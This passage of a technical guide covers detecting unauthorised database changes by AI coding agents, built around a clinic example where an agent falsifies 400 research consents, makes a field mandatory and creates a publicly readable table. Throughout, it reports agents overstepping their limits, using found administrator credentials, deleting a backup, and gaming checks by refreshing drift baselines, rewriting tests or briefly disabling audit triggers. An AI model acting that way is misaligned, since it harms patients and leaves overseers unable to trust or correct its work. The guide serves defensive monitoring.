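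Reading the script is better, but a reviewer can easily miss a short line in a long migration, such as `ALTER TABLE consents DISABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;` among 300 lines that add tables and indexes. Asking the agent to be careful may make this worse by lengthening the script. For one rule that Kalumin and Deshpande tested, the generated SQL averaged 16 words when the prompt left the rules out and 153 words when it listed them. Several statements in that study also contained placeholders with no warning, and running them unchanged would have corrupted the database. Nobody seems to have measured how often reviewers miss such lines, so the effect of length is plausible but unproven.

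Logs can also mislead when an agent uses the application's database account, which developers often allow because its password is already in the project's settings. The log then records the agent's writes under the same account as the forms that receptionists submit. The 400 consents would look like ordinary use of the application, except that their timestamps would all fall within the same second.

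A separate account for the agent helps only while the agent uses it. When an agent switches to an administrator's password it has found, as some did in Kaya and colleagues' trials, a log that identifies users only by login will attribute the agent's changes to the administrator.

### Which check can see which change

A frozen-schema test compares the live structure with an approved version, and a record comparison compares the data at two points in time. A write audit records who changed what and when, while data lineage records where copied data came from. In the table, each check is assumed to cover the whole database, including its settings and access rules.

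| Type of change | Frozen-schema test | Record comparison | Write audit | Data lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty values filled with a default | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Column type narrowed | Yes | Yes, if it compares values | Only if it logs structural commands | No |
| Rows marked as deleted | No | Yes, if it compares values | Yes | No |
| Side effect of a trigger or cascade | Only if the trigger or rule is new or altered | Yes, if it covers every affected table | Usually, but some MySQL set-ups miss cascades | Only if data moves |
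| Masking or access rule loosened | Yes | Only if it queries from a restricted account | Only if it logs structural commands | No |
| Retention period shortened | Only if the period is part of the stored schema | Yes, if the period is stored as a record; otherwise only after data disappears | Yes, if it logs settings; the later deletion appears under the clean-up job | No |
| Table renamed or replaced | Yes | Not reliably, because the rows can match | Only if it logs structural commands | Yes, if the rows were copied |
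| Data copied elsewhere | Only if the copy creates a new table | Only if it covers the destination | Only if it covers the destination | Yes |

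## Deciding what is protected and what the agent may change

Every check in that table compares the database with a description of what it should contain, which a person has to write before the agent starts. The description includes an inventory of the protected data and who is responsible for it, which rarely changes. It also includes an approved-change list, written separately for each task, of the changes that may remain after the task is finished.

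### The inventory of protected data

The database's own catalogue lists every table, column, type, constraint, trigger and permission, so the clinic can export most of the inventory. The catalogue doesn't show which entries matter. That depends on law, contracts and the clinic's rules, and somebody has to go through the export and mark them. The result might begin like this:

| Object | What needs specific authority | Owner |
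|---|---|---|
| `consents.research_consent` | Any change to a value, or to whether the field may be empty | Privacy officer |
| `patients.name`, `patients.phone` | Any change to a value or type, and any copy | Practice manager |
| `patients.allergies`, `prescriptions.dose_mg` | Any change to a value or type | Medical director |
| Row-level security, permissions, and triggers or cascades that write to these tables | Any change to the text of a rule or to what it covers | Database administrator |
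| The `access_log_retention` row in `settings` | Any change to the period | Privacy officer |
| New columns in `patients` | Adding one | The developer |

The owner should be someone who can approve or refuse a change, because the owner is also the person to tell when one happens. In this clinic, the developer can approve a new column in the patients table but no changes to the consents table.

The inventory also needs a rule for objects it doesn't list. In the tidy-up task that Kaya and colleagues set, agents deleted a backup copy that was missing from the list of tables in use. It is safer to treat an unlisted object as protected until somebody has classified it. Kaya and colleagues also advise against keeping a backup where the agent's own account can reach it.

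Triggers belong in the inventory because they give a statement more ways to change data. Zhang and colleagues built a program, EffectMatch, that checks an agent's changes before the commit. It will not start an operation if it finds that the operation could make a lasting change that the program can neither observe nor block.

### Turning the brief into a list

For the clinic's task, the approved-change list has one entry:

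```text
Task:       add preferred language to patient records
Approver:   the developer
Valid for:  one run, on schema version 41, until 18:00 today

1. Add column patients.preferred_language
   (type text, may be empty, empty in all 10,000 rows)

Everything else stays as it is.
```

The brief asked for the column "so that appointment reminders can go out in the right language". The agent would have to ask before adding a reminder table or changing the consents, because neither is on the list. This applies even though it could argue that the table serves the brief's purpose and that the failing test had to pass before the work was finished.

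The note about 10,000 empty rows is included because one comparison program might report a new column and another 10,000 altered rows. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues decide in advance what counts as one change. They also decide in advance whether to count every write or only the net difference between the start and the end.

Sometimes the right outcome depends on what is in the database. In one example, the agent is asked to cancel the unshipped items in an order. The owner can't list those items from memory, but she can write the rule. A calculation separate from the agent then applies the rule to the initial records to determine which items to cancel and how much to refund. Shipped items must stay unchanged.

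### Why the agent must not write it

If the agent derives the list from its own planned call or its own report, the comparison becomes what Zhang and colleagues call self-attestation. Once the clinic's agent had decided to change the 400 consents and the reminder table, it could have added entries for them to the list, and the database would then have matched the list.

Having the agent list what it may change before it starts work isn't a reliable fix. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a manipulated prompt could then give the agent extra authority through the approval process.

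A different model could draft the list, but a person would still have to read it. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that a model writing formal access rules in one attempt got 62.5% of the prohibitions wrong. Many of these rules passed the syntax checks but prohibited nothing. The model also repeatedly changed "the assigned nurse" to anyone with the role of nurse. A privacy officer who would probably spot that error in a plain sentence might well miss it in a policy language.

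For common tasks, the clinic could keep templates that its owners have already approved, such as "add one optional column to one table". Templates are less flexible than a fresh list but easier to verify. *Agenra*, a policy language for agents (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), adds a further safeguard by requiring every action to fit both the user's permissions and a separate ceiling set by the application. With a ceiling based on the inventory, a developer in a hurry could not approve a change to the consents.

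People can also write rules that leave most decisions for later. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day that included seven actions nobody had requested. Some participants set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance, while others approved each action as it came up. The share of unrequested actions blocked was about 20 percentage points lower among those who wrote rules. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and often said yes when asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, 133 had a person's approval. The study covered everyday tasks such as email and purchases, so the figures may not carry over to database owners. Still, a rule such as "ask me about other tables" postpones the decision until the agent is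 waiting and the reason for the change sounds sensible.

### Tables, columns or exact values

A list can be more or less precise. Suppose the clinic's next task is to correct the phone number of patient 88:

| Level of detail | Entry | Effort | What it still lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Update one row in `patients` | Very little | A change to the wrong patient, or to her allergies |
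| Column | Update `phone` in one row of `patients` | The writer must know the schema | The wrong patient, or a wrong number |
| Exact value | In row 88, change `phone` from 555-010-4471 to 555-010-4477 | The writer must know the old and new values | Nothing else in the data it covers |

*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026), which tests whether models respect access rules when they write queries, sets permissions at the column level. Each permission consists of a table, a column and an operation, which here would be (patients, phone, update). This is a good format for a list of permissions, but each entry also needs a limit on the number of rows. Otherwise an agent could overwrite all 10,000 phone numbers.

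In their invoice example, Zhang and colleagues compare only the operation, the table and the number of writes. This catches the extra notification, but it would accept an invoice marked "void" instead of "paid". Their program can also compare exact values, but the approval then has to be more detailed.

A table-level list would have exposed every unauthorised change in the clinic's original task, because the agent made them all outside the patients table. But it would have missed a shortened phone column or a disabled access rule on the patients table. A reasonable compromise is to list exact values for protected columns and use column-level entries elsewhere. For values nobody can know in advance, such as timestamps, the entry can give a range, which Agenra also allows.

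Writing a new list of permissions for each task avoids a problem that widening an old list can cause when entries have a limited number of uses. Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of a task in which the agent may delete A and B once each. The program checks the permission for B before the one for A. Somebody then widens the permission for B to cover either object. When the agent deletes A, it now uses up the widened permission, so it can no longer delete B but can delete A again.

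### How far permissions shorten the work

The clinic doesn't need to spend as much effort checking for changes that the agent's account can't make. For the work on the language column, it could have created an account that owned the patients table, had no rights on the consents table and could not create tables. PostgreSQL would have rejected the consent update, the new mandatory rule and the reminder table. The account could still have overwritten allergies, so the clinic would have needed the list for the patients table.

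Permissions work better when they fit the task and not just the job. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested this on written tasks for an invented company. Limits based on each department's role removed 27.9% of the unneeded access, weighted by risk, compared with granting everything. Adding a small model that predicted the permissions for each task raised this to 84.4%. But the score also rises when a needed permission is removed. About one task in five lost at least one permission it needed, while the limit set before the experiment was one in ten. The permissions were also as broad as "read the database", so even a correct prediction would not have kept an agent out of the consents table.

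Kaya and colleagues compared narrow permissions with their denylist of destructive patterns. For this part of their study, they scripted 22 mistakes instead of using a model, and ran them on databases with the vendors' documented least-privilege accounts, with the denylist, and with both. The table counts mistakes that permanently destroyed marked rows under the default account, once each for PostgreSQL, MySQL and MariaDB.

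| Class of mistake | Cases | Stopped by least privilege | Stopped by the stronger denylist | Stopped by both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping tables or other objects | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Mass deletion of rows | 12 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Mass update of rows | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Schema change | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Dropping a table with a found credential | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Cleaning production instead of staging | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
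| Wiping everything | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Statements written to evade the denylist | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Destructive statement in a transaction later rolled back | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The researchers defined least privilege as using an account that can't make schema changes, so it stopped all of them. It didn't stop any mass updates, because the account could still edit rows, as the vendors' guidance allows.

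The denylist's perfect score on mass updates is no more impressive, because the same people wrote the denylist and the test mistakes in the same week. One of its rules rejects any update without a WHERE clause, and none of the mass updates in the test had one. The clinic's consent update does, so that rule would let it through. No difference between the two methods was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. They recommend using a denylist only in addition to narrow permissions.

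In the trials with live agents, narrow permissions helped where they withheld the operation that caused the damage. On Valkey, a key-value database, agents using the default account permanently lost original records in 48 of 432 trials, mostly through commands that empty a whole database. With the narrow account, which lacked those commands, the number fell to zero. On PostgreSQL, records were lost in 21 trials with either account, because most of the losses came from row deletions that both accounts allowed. In the task with the nearly full disk, the narrow account could not empty or drop a table, but in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL the agent worked around this by deleting rows from the same table, either in the next statement or later in the session.

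A credential left within an agent's reach defeats any limit on the agent's own account.

### Rules the database enforces

A constraint applies to every write, whichever account sends it. The clinic could have required a signature date for every agreement:

```sql
ALTER TABLE consents ADD CONSTRAINT agreement_needs_date
  CHECK (research_consent IS DISTINCT FROM 'agreed'
         OR signed_on IS NOT NULL);
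```

None of the 400 patients had signed anything, so with this rule the agent's update would have failed and changed no rows. An agent could still invent 400 dates, and one whose account owned the table could remove the rule, but either change would be more conspicuous than filling in an empty field.

Owners often leave such rules to the application, so an agent that writes directly to the database bypasses them. The six undeclared rules that Kalumin and Deshpande tested were all left to the application. One was the limit of five advisees, four required identifiers, names and email addresses to be unique across several tables, and one gave everyone with the same role the same access profile. For each rule, the researchers described one specific write and asked each of their two models for the SQL five times. None of the 60 statements included a check.

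That result is hardly surprising for the limit of five advisees, which no model could have guessed. But a careful programmer might have checked that identifiers were unique, since that is a common convention. The test is small and uses one schema, and the researchers are arguing for their own database feature. Still, it shows that the agent has to learn an undeclared rule from somewhere, because the database won't reject a write that breaks it.

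When the prompt listed the rules, 40 of the 60 answers were statements that silently changed nothing if a condition failed, 15 raised an error, 4 contained no check and one was empty. Even a statement that checks first and raises an error can let a rule be broken when two agents write at once. If the limit is five advisees per instructor, each agent may count four, conclude that there is room for one more and add a student, leaving the instructor with six. PostgreSQL's strictest isolation level can prevent this by making simultaneous transactions behave as if they had run one after another, provided that the program retries those the database rejects. Only one of the 60 answers used it.

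Databases can efficiently enforce rules about a single row, unique values in one table and links between tables. To enforce a limit such as five advisees per adviser, the owner usually has to write a trigger, which can fail when two writes happen at once. Kalumin and Deshpande have built a PostgreSQL extension for such rules, but it is experimental, so for now owners should test their own triggers with simultaneous writes.

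### Approvals that go stale

Even a precise list can be out of date by the time the agent commits. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* collects 17 published security advisories for three agent products in which an approval did not cover what the agent then did. In five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of a script the user had approved by name. In the other twelve, the approval did not cover the whole action even when it was given. For instance, one product showed the user a command without its hidden arguments. Thirteen of the advisories concern a single product, OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

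In its tests of authority that changes mid-task, the same study also varied what the agent could find out. Each of the five models worked through 18 invented tasks that ended in a lasting write, which the system prompt allowed only while the approval and its conditions still held. After the agent's first preparation or write, either the approval or a fact it depended on changed. Some runs gave the agent no signal, some included a notice with the result of the preparation, and some gave it a tool for checking the approval's status. Each task ran with two different changes, so each model had 36 runs for each kind of signal. The table shows how many ended in an unauthorised write when the service did not check authority itself.

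| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some of the requests, and the remaining runs are not a random sample. The figures for runs without a signal also need care because in 22 of the 36, the agent's tools could not have revealed the change, so if the agent finished the task, it inevitably did so without authorisation. Comparing the notice with the status tool is more informative. The three most capable models almost always stopped when they received a notice of the change, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool to check for it, in 34 of its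 36 runs.

Even a well-behaved model can't prevent an unauthorized write if the approval changes after its last turn. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, has a component that pauses an agent until a person approves its action, then carries out the action without checking again. In 23 test runs where something changed during that pause, all 28 waiting writes went through without authority. Sometimes the agent's own work causes the change. In one test, all five models grouped two writes that a person had approved for version 7 of a record. The first write created version 8, so the approval for the second no longer applied, but LangChain carried out both.

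The remedy is to check the approval in the same transaction as the write. For the clinic, a program outside the agent's control could run this:

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT 1 FROM approvals
  WHERE id = 17 AND status = 'live' AND schema_version = 41
    AND expires_at > now()
  FOR UPDATE;
-- the program rolls back here if no row comes back
ALTER TABLE patients ADD COLUMN preferred_language text;
UPDATE approvals SET status = 'used' WHERE id = 17;
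COMMIT;
```

FOR UPDATE locks the approval, so nobody can withdraw it between the check and the commit. Marking it as used prevents a retry from using it again. The program also has to compare the schema version with the live database and block other migrations until it commits.

A single approval must meet all the conditions. Suppose approval 17 is live but applies to schema version 41, and the schema is now at version 42. Approval 18 applied to version 42, but the developer has withdrawn it. A program that checks separately whether any approval is live and whether any approval matches the current version will find both conditions met, even though no live approval covers the change.

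In the study's tests, services that checked authority together with the write let through no unauthorised changes and, in runs where nothing had changed, refused no legitimate ones. That follows from the design, since the service and the scoring program applied the same rule. The clinic's transaction also depends on PostgreSQL. MySQL commits automatically before a structural change, which would release the lock early, so the developer could withdraw the approval just before the column was added.

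## Testing that the schema has not changed

After the approved migration commits, the clinic still has to check whether the agent changed the schema anywhere else. The frozen-schema test does this by comparing the live schema with the approved version. It reads only the database catalogue, so its running time does not increase with the number of patients.

### Building the test

The test begins by turning the live catalogue into text, with one line per object. This PostgreSQL query does that for columns and constraints:

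```sql
SET search_path = '';

SELECT 'column' AS kind,
       format('%s.%I', a.attrelid::regclass, a.attname) AS name,
       concat_ws(' ', format_type(a.atttypid, a.atttypmod),
                 CASE WHEN a.attnotnull THEN 'not null' END,
                 'default ' || pg_get_expr(d.adbin, d.adrelid)) AS definition
FROM pg_attribute a
JOIN pg_class c ON c.oid = a.attrelid
LEFT JOIN pg_attrdef d ON d.adrelid = a.attrelid AND d.adnum = a.attnum
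WHERE c.relnamespace = 'public'::regnamespace AND c.relkind IN ('r', 'p')
  AND a.attnum > 0 AND NOT a.attisdropped
UNION ALL
SELECT 'constraint', format('%s.%I', conrelid::regclass, conname),
       pg_get_constraintdef(oid)
FROM pg_constraint
WHERE connamespace = 'public'::regnamespace
  AND contype <> 'n';  -- not-null rules are already in the column lines
```

Similar functions print the definitions of triggers, functions and views. The query reads PostgreSQL's internal catalogue because the standard alternative, the information schema, lists only the objects that the current account has some right to. A test that used the information schema from an account with few privileges could miss a whole table.

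The same schema must always produce the same text. PostgreSQL doesn't guarantee the order of the rows, so the test program sorts them by kind and name. The first line of the query empties the search path (the list of places where PostgreSQL looks for a table) so that PostgreSQL prints names in full. Otherwise it might print `consents` in one session and `public.consents` in another, and the test would report a difference that doesn't exist.

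The program then calculates a hash of each line, a short code that for practical purposes changes whenever the text does. If the sorted lines have the hashes h₁ to hₙ, the fingerprint of the whole schema is

H = SHA-256(h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ … ‖ hₙ)

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and ‖ means joining the codes end to end. Comparing H shows whether anything changed, and comparing the individual hashes shows which objects changed. Nobody can turn a hash back into a definition, so the clinic stores the lines as well.

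The approved lines and the test program belong somewhere the agent can't change them, such as a separate repository with its own login. The clinic runs the comparison after every agent session. It also runs scheduled comparisons, because an agent may have used another login or set up a job that acts later.

```text
expected = approved schema 41 + the approved-change list
live     = lines from the catalogue, sorted

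if fingerprint(live) = fingerprint(expected): pass
otherwise:
    for each object that differs or is on one side only:
        print extra, missing or changed, with both definitions
    fail
```

For a single new column, the clinic can get the expected schema by adding one line to the stored text. For a longer migration, it is easier to load schema 41 into an empty scratch database, run the migration there and read the resulting catalogue. A person must first check the migration against the approved-change list. The clinic must also check the scratch database's address, to avoid a loss like the one at Supabase that Madden describes.

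### The clinic's result

After the agent's session, the test prints something like this:

```text
approved  column  patients.preferred_language  text
CHANGED   column  consents.research_consent    text -> text not null
EXTRA     table   reminders                    name text, phone text
EXTRA     grant   reminders to PUBLIC          all privileges
FAIL: 3 differences from the approved schema
```

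The test flags the mandatory consent field and the open reminder table, but not the approved column. It doesn't detect the 400 altered consents, because changing the values in a column doesn't change the column's definition. If the agent had stopped after filling them in, the test would have passed.

In this case, anyone who remembers the 400 gaps can infer from the mandatory rule in the output that something filled them. Identifying the patients requires comparing the records.

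Once the owners have resolved the differences, schema 42 should be schema 41 plus the approved column. If somebody makes a new baseline by copying the live schema, any remaining difference becomes approved.

### What the fingerprint has to cover

A fingerprint that covers only tables and columns misses many of the changes that matter most:

| Part of the schema | A change the test would miss without it |
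|---|---|
| Column types, with lengths and decimal places | A dose column now keeps one decimal place |
| Whether a field may be empty | The research-consent field becomes mandatory |
| Defaults | Every new patient's research consent starts as "agreed" |
| Primary, unique and foreign keys | Two patients can share a number, or deleting a patient now deletes her consents |
| Other constraints | An agreement no longer needs a signature date |
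| Triggers, and whether each is switched on | The audit trigger on consents still exists but is disabled |
| Functions, with their full text | The audit trigger runs as before, but its function now does nothing |
| Views | The list for researchers no longer leaves out patients who refused |
| Row-level security and masking rules, with their full text | A rule keeps its name but lets every account read every row |
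| Grants, owners, accounts and role memberships | The agent's account joins an administrator role |
| Retention settings | The clinic now keeps its access log for a month instead of a year |

The clinic keeps its retention period in a row of the settings table, so the test has to read that row as well as the catalogue.

Accounts need special attention because they often belong to the whole server rather than to one database. After a scripted mistake created a superuser in MySQL and MariaDB, Kaya and colleagues restored both systems from a backup of the application's databases, but the superuser remained. A clinic that restores its data after an incident should therefore rerun the schema test and include accounts in it.

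An incomplete fingerprint doesn't produce an error, so its gaps are easy to overlook. Before their main experiment, Kaya and colleagues deliberately damaged each database and required their comparison to detect the damage. The clinic can test its fingerprint the same way on a scratch copy, making one change from each row of the table.

### Migration files or the live database

A migration tool's validation command often checks only the migration files, so it does not test whether the schema has changed. According to Redgate's *Validate*, the migration tool Flyway records a checksum of each file when it runs the file, and later compares this with the file in the project. Liquibase's *What is a Changeset checksum?* describes a similar check on each change in a file. Sqitch, another migration tool, compares hashes of its deployment scripts.

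These checks find a script that somebody edited after running it, but they don't read the tables. If the clinic's agent sends `ALTER TABLE` statements straight to the database, every file still matches its checksum and validation passes.

Prisma 8 works differently but has a similar gap. Each database carries a marker that records which version of the schema it should match. Madden writes that if someone changes the database directly, the next verify, status or migrate command will report it. According to Prisma's *The migration graph*, however, the check before a migration reads only the marker, and the migrate command checks the tables only after it has run something, so it doesn't check them when there is nothing to run. A clinic that relies on Prisma should schedule `prisma db verify --schema-only`, which does compare the tables.

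Drift detection compares the live schema with an expected one. Redgate's *Checking production environments for drift* explains that Flyway can get the expected schema either from a snapshot saved after each deployment or by rebuilding it in a separate database from the migrations that have run. Comparing against a snapshot reveals only changes made after it was taken, so if the clinic took its first snapshot after the agent's session, the check would miss the mandatory consent field. A rebuild would expose the field as long as no migration contained it. Flyway can also compare rows that the owner has listed as static data, which would suit the retention setting.

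Liquibase can compare a database with another database or with a stored snapshot. According to Liquibase's *--diff-types*, the default comparison covers tables, columns, keys, indexes, unique constraints and views. Triggers, functions and check constraints require the paid edition, and the list of types for ordinary databases includes no grants or access rules. According to Liquibase's *diff*, the command doesn't check the length of data types, so it would miss an agent shortening a phone column from 20 characters to 10.

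Atlas, another migration tool, includes grants, roles and row-level security in its drift check. Its vendor, a competitor of Flyway and Liquibase, says that both leave these out. Liquibase's own list supports the claim about Liquibase. A Flyway user can test the claim about Flyway by granting a permission on a scratch copy and running the check.

| Command | What it compares | Finds the mandatory consent field if the agent added it directly |
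|---|---|---|
| `flyway validate` | Migration files with the checksums recorded when they ran | No |
| `sqitch check` | Deployment scripts with the hashes of those that ran | No |
| `prisma db migrate`, with nothing to run | The database's marker with the migration history | No |
| `prisma db verify --schema-only` | Live tables with the schema the application declares | Yes |
| `liquibase diff` | Two databases, or a database and a snapshot | Yes |
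| `flyway check -drift` | The live schema with a snapshot or a rebuilt schema | Yes, unless the snapshot already contains it |
| `atlas migrate drift` | The live schema with the one its migrations define | Yes |

Every command in the table can pass, even for the mandatory consent field, if the agent writes its changes as a migration and runs it through the tool, as coding agents often do. The new file then matches its checksum, and the live schema matches the migrations. These tools check whether the database agrees with the project's files, not whether an owner approved those files. The frozen-schema test catches the change only because its baseline comes from the approved-change list.

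The migration files are still worth checking, because a reviewer can reject a migration before it runs. The clinic can run a proposed migration in the scratch database and compare the resulting schema changes with the approved-change list. This is more reliable than reading 300 lines of SQL, and it doesn't affect the production database.

### A trigger that runs on schema changes

PostgreSQL can also react to a schema change while it is happening, using an event trigger, which is a function that runs when somebody issues a particular kind of command. PostgreSQL's *Overview of Event Trigger Behavior* lists CREATE, ALTER, DROP, GRANT and REVOKE among these commands. A trigger on the `ddl_command_end` event runs after the change but before the commit. If the trigger raises an error, PostgreSQL undoes the change.

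During the agent's task, the clinic could use this to reject schema changes outside the patients table:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION guard.only_patients() RETURNS event_trigger
LANGUAGE plpgsql AS $$
BEGIN
  IF EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM pg_event_trigger_ddl_commands()
             WHERE object_identity IS DISTINCT FROM 'public.patients')
  THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'schema change outside the approved table';
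  END IF;
END $$;

CREATE EVENT TRIGGER only_patients ON ddl_command_end
  EXECUTE FUNCTION guard.only_patients();
```

The command that adds the new column succeeds, but the commands that make the consent field mandatory and create the reminder table fail. The 400 false consents remain because the agent wrote them with an ordinary update, which doesn't set off an event trigger, and had already committed that update as a separate statement.

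This function would also let the agent shorten the phone column, since that is a change to the patients table. It doesn't stop deletions, because the list it reads leaves out dropped objects. The clinic needs a second trigger for those, on the `sql_drop` event.

PostgreSQL's event triggers don't run for commands that change databases, accounts or role memberships, or for commands that change event triggers themselves. An agent with a superuser account, such as the one quickstart guides usually use, can therefore drop an event trigger without setting it off. It can also disable all event triggers for a connection with one setting.

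A periodic comparison can find changes the agent made while the trigger was off, if they are still there. It can also show that the trigger is missing, if the fingerprint includes event triggers. The event trigger can record the exact time and login for each change, which a nightly comparison can't determine. The clinic would benefit from using both.

### Blocking or alerting

An event trigger can block an agent's schema change. A check before deployment runs after the change has been made, so it can only block the next migration and leaves the change in the database. Atlas' *Database Schema Drift Detection for Versioned Migrations* describes such a check, which either stops the deployment when it finds a difference or prints the difference and continues. Stopping is useful because a migration written for one structure may fail halfway on another.

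If the clinic deploys once a month, a deployment check might not find the mandatory consent field for weeks. A scheduled comparison that alerts somebody would find it much sooner. Atlas' *Detecting and Preventing Database Schema Drift* recommends using both. Atlas sells both, but the reasoning also applies to home-made checks.

A check meant to block a deployment can also let it through. Redgate's *Check Drift* warns that when someone chains several Flyway commands, the later ones run even if the drift check returns an error. The check therefore has to run as a separate step, and the deployment script has to stop if it fails. Atlas skips its deployment check when the database's latest migration isn't in the Atlas registry, the online store from which it fetches the expected schema. An agent could cause this by applying its own migration, so the clinic should treat a skipped check as a failed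 one.

Automatic repair is riskier. Flyway can deploy by making the database match a stored model of the schema, which by default reverses all drift. In the clinic, this would remove the mandatory rule and could delete the reminder table before anyone found out who had read the phone numbers. The 400 false consents would remain, and there would be less evidence to explain them.

It makes sense for the clinic to block the agent's account from making any schema change outside its list, and to send alerts about changes by other accounts. A database administrator repairing a fault at night may have a good reason to make an unlisted change, and an alert still lets the owner question it in the morning. When the clinic first turns on a deployment check, it can follow Atlas's advice to print the differences without blocking, so that staff can sort out the old ones first.

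### Changes reversed between two runs

Suppose the agent disables the audit trigger on the consents table, alters 400 values and enables the trigger again. The schema has the same fingerprint before and after, so the test passes, even though the values have changed and the audit table has no record of it.

Comparing the schema more often hardly helps when the whole sequence takes a second. An event trigger would run on both `ALTER TABLE` commands and could record them. The record has to go somewhere the agent's account can't edit, or the agent could remove it along with the other traces.

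### Baselines the agent can rewrite

The migration tools Flyway and Liquibase each have a command for accepting a difference that the owner decides to keep, and either command makes an edited migration look untouched. Redgate's *Repair* describes the Flyway command, which updates the recorded checksums to match the current files. Liquibase's *clear-checksums* describes a command that erases all recorded checksums, and Liquibase then calculates new ones at the next update.

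The same can happen to a snapshot of the live schema. Redgate's *Drift analysis* recommends keeping snapshots in a history table, and Redgate's *Tutorial* shows that this table is in the database under test. One command takes a new snapshot at any time, so an agent with enough access can change the schema and then run the command. The next check will compare the unauthorised schema with itself.

An agent could refresh the baseline without intending to deceive anyone. If its task is to get a deployment through and the drift check fails, taking a new snapshot is a quick way to make the check pass. Zhong and colleagues found agents that rewrote tests for much the same reason. Madden argues that agents tend to use any bypass mentioned in an error message. If so, mentioning a baseline refresh in the message would itself be risky.

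Code review may also miss the change if the agent submits a migration together with a regenerated schema file, because the two files agree. The clinic should not give the agent permission to change the baseline. Instead, a separate program should produce the new version from the approved-change list. The owner of each protected object can then compare the old and new definitions.

### Harmless differences

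Staff learn to ignore a test that keeps reporting harmless differences. Prisma's *Migration histories* describes how this could happen with an older version of Prisma. After a developer edited a migration that had already run, every later deployment printed a warning, even when the final schemas matched. Someone who has dismissed that warning for six months may well dismiss a new one about the consents table too.

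Formatting changes can also cause false alarms. Liquibase changed its checksums to ignore spacing in views and procedures, because a text editor can alter the spacing when someone merely opens a file. Event triggers can cause false alarms too, because PostgreSQL runs them for routine work such as rebuilding an index or refreshing a stored query result.

Where they can, staff should remove the cause of a harmless difference by fixing the order and format of the text or by properly approving the object. When a difference will take time to resolve, a monitoring program can use the hash of the live schema in Atlas's drift report. The hash stays the same until another object drifts, so the program can send an alert only when the hash changes instead of every night.

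Exclusion lists need more care. Atlas lets owners exclude objects that another tool maintains, and one of its example patterns excludes every access policy and function. In the clinic, that pattern would hide any change to the rules on who may see a patient's row. It is safer to exclude objects one by one, with a reason and an owner for each, and never to exclude anything in the inventory of protected data.

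### Databases without a declared schema

Some databases have little or no declared structure to test. In MongoDB, for example, documents in the same collection can have different fields by default. Kaya and colleagues excluded their task about a new required field on orders from their main analysis because it means something different on a database without a schema. PostgreSQL can make the field mandatory for all future orders, but in MongoDB an agent may only add it to existing documents, so later orders could still lack it.

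The clinic would have to build its fingerprint from other material, such as the indexes, accounts, permissions and, often, retention settings that these databases still have. Kaya and colleagues included these in their comparison. Where the database supports validation rules, the owner can also add them so that the test has a declared structure to compare.

Another option is to infer a structure from the records by listing which fields occur and what type of value each one holds. For the clinic's consents, the list would show that the research field contains either text or nothing before the agent's session, and only text afterwards. This test would reveal that the gaps had disappeared, which the catalogue test on PostgreSQL can't do. But the list would not have changed if the agent had filled 399 of the 400 gaps.

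The same problem occurs in PostgreSQL when an application stores whole documents in a single column. The catalogue then records one `jsonb` column, and an agent can rename or remove any field in the documents without changing the schema.

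## Comparing records before and after, and before the commit

The frozen-schema test can't detect the 400 false consents, so the clinic has to compare the records themselves. It can do this after the agent finishes, or while the agent's transaction is still open and the clinic can cancel it.

### The state diff

A state diff lists every row and schema object that differs between two moments. The frozen-schema test supplies the schema part. For the rows, a program needs a copy of each table from before the session. It matches the old table T₀ with the new table T₁ by primary key, the column that identifies each row, and sorts the differences into three groups:

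- **added:** rows in T₁ whose key is not in T₀
- **deleted:** rows in T₀ whose key is not in T₁
- **altered:** pairs of rows with the same key and different contents

In PostgreSQL, one query finds all three for the consents table:

```sql
SELECT coalesce(b.id, a.id) AS id,
       b.research_consent AS old_value,
       a.research_consent AS new_value
FROM snapshot.consents b
FULL JOIN public.consents a ON a.id = b.id
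WHERE a IS DISTINCT FROM b;
```

FULL JOIN keeps rows that exist on only one side, and IS DISTINCT FROM treats an empty (NULL) field as different from a filled one. With SQL's ordinary `<>` operator, comparing an empty field with "agreed" gives neither true nor false, so the query leaves the row out. A diff that compared the consent field with `<>` would miss the 400 rows that the agent changed.

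The patients table needs a different query that names the original columns. Because of the approved new column, the table's old and new rows have different numbers of columns, and PostgreSQL can't compare them whole.

The program then checks the differences against the approved-change list:

```text
approved  patients   new column, empty in all 10,000 rows
ALTERED   consents   400 rows     research_consent: (empty) -> agreed
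ADDED     reminders  10,000 rows
FAIL: changes to 2 tables are not on the approved-change list
```

Any change that isn't on the list is a failure, however sensible it looks. A listed change that didn't happen is also a failure, because the agent hasn't done its task.

The old copy also gives the clinic the 400 identifiers and old values it needs for the repair. But it is a second copy of protected data, so it needs the same access rules as the original, except that the agent's account should have no access to it. An agent that could edit the old copy could hide a change by making the two copies match.

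### Agent-Diff

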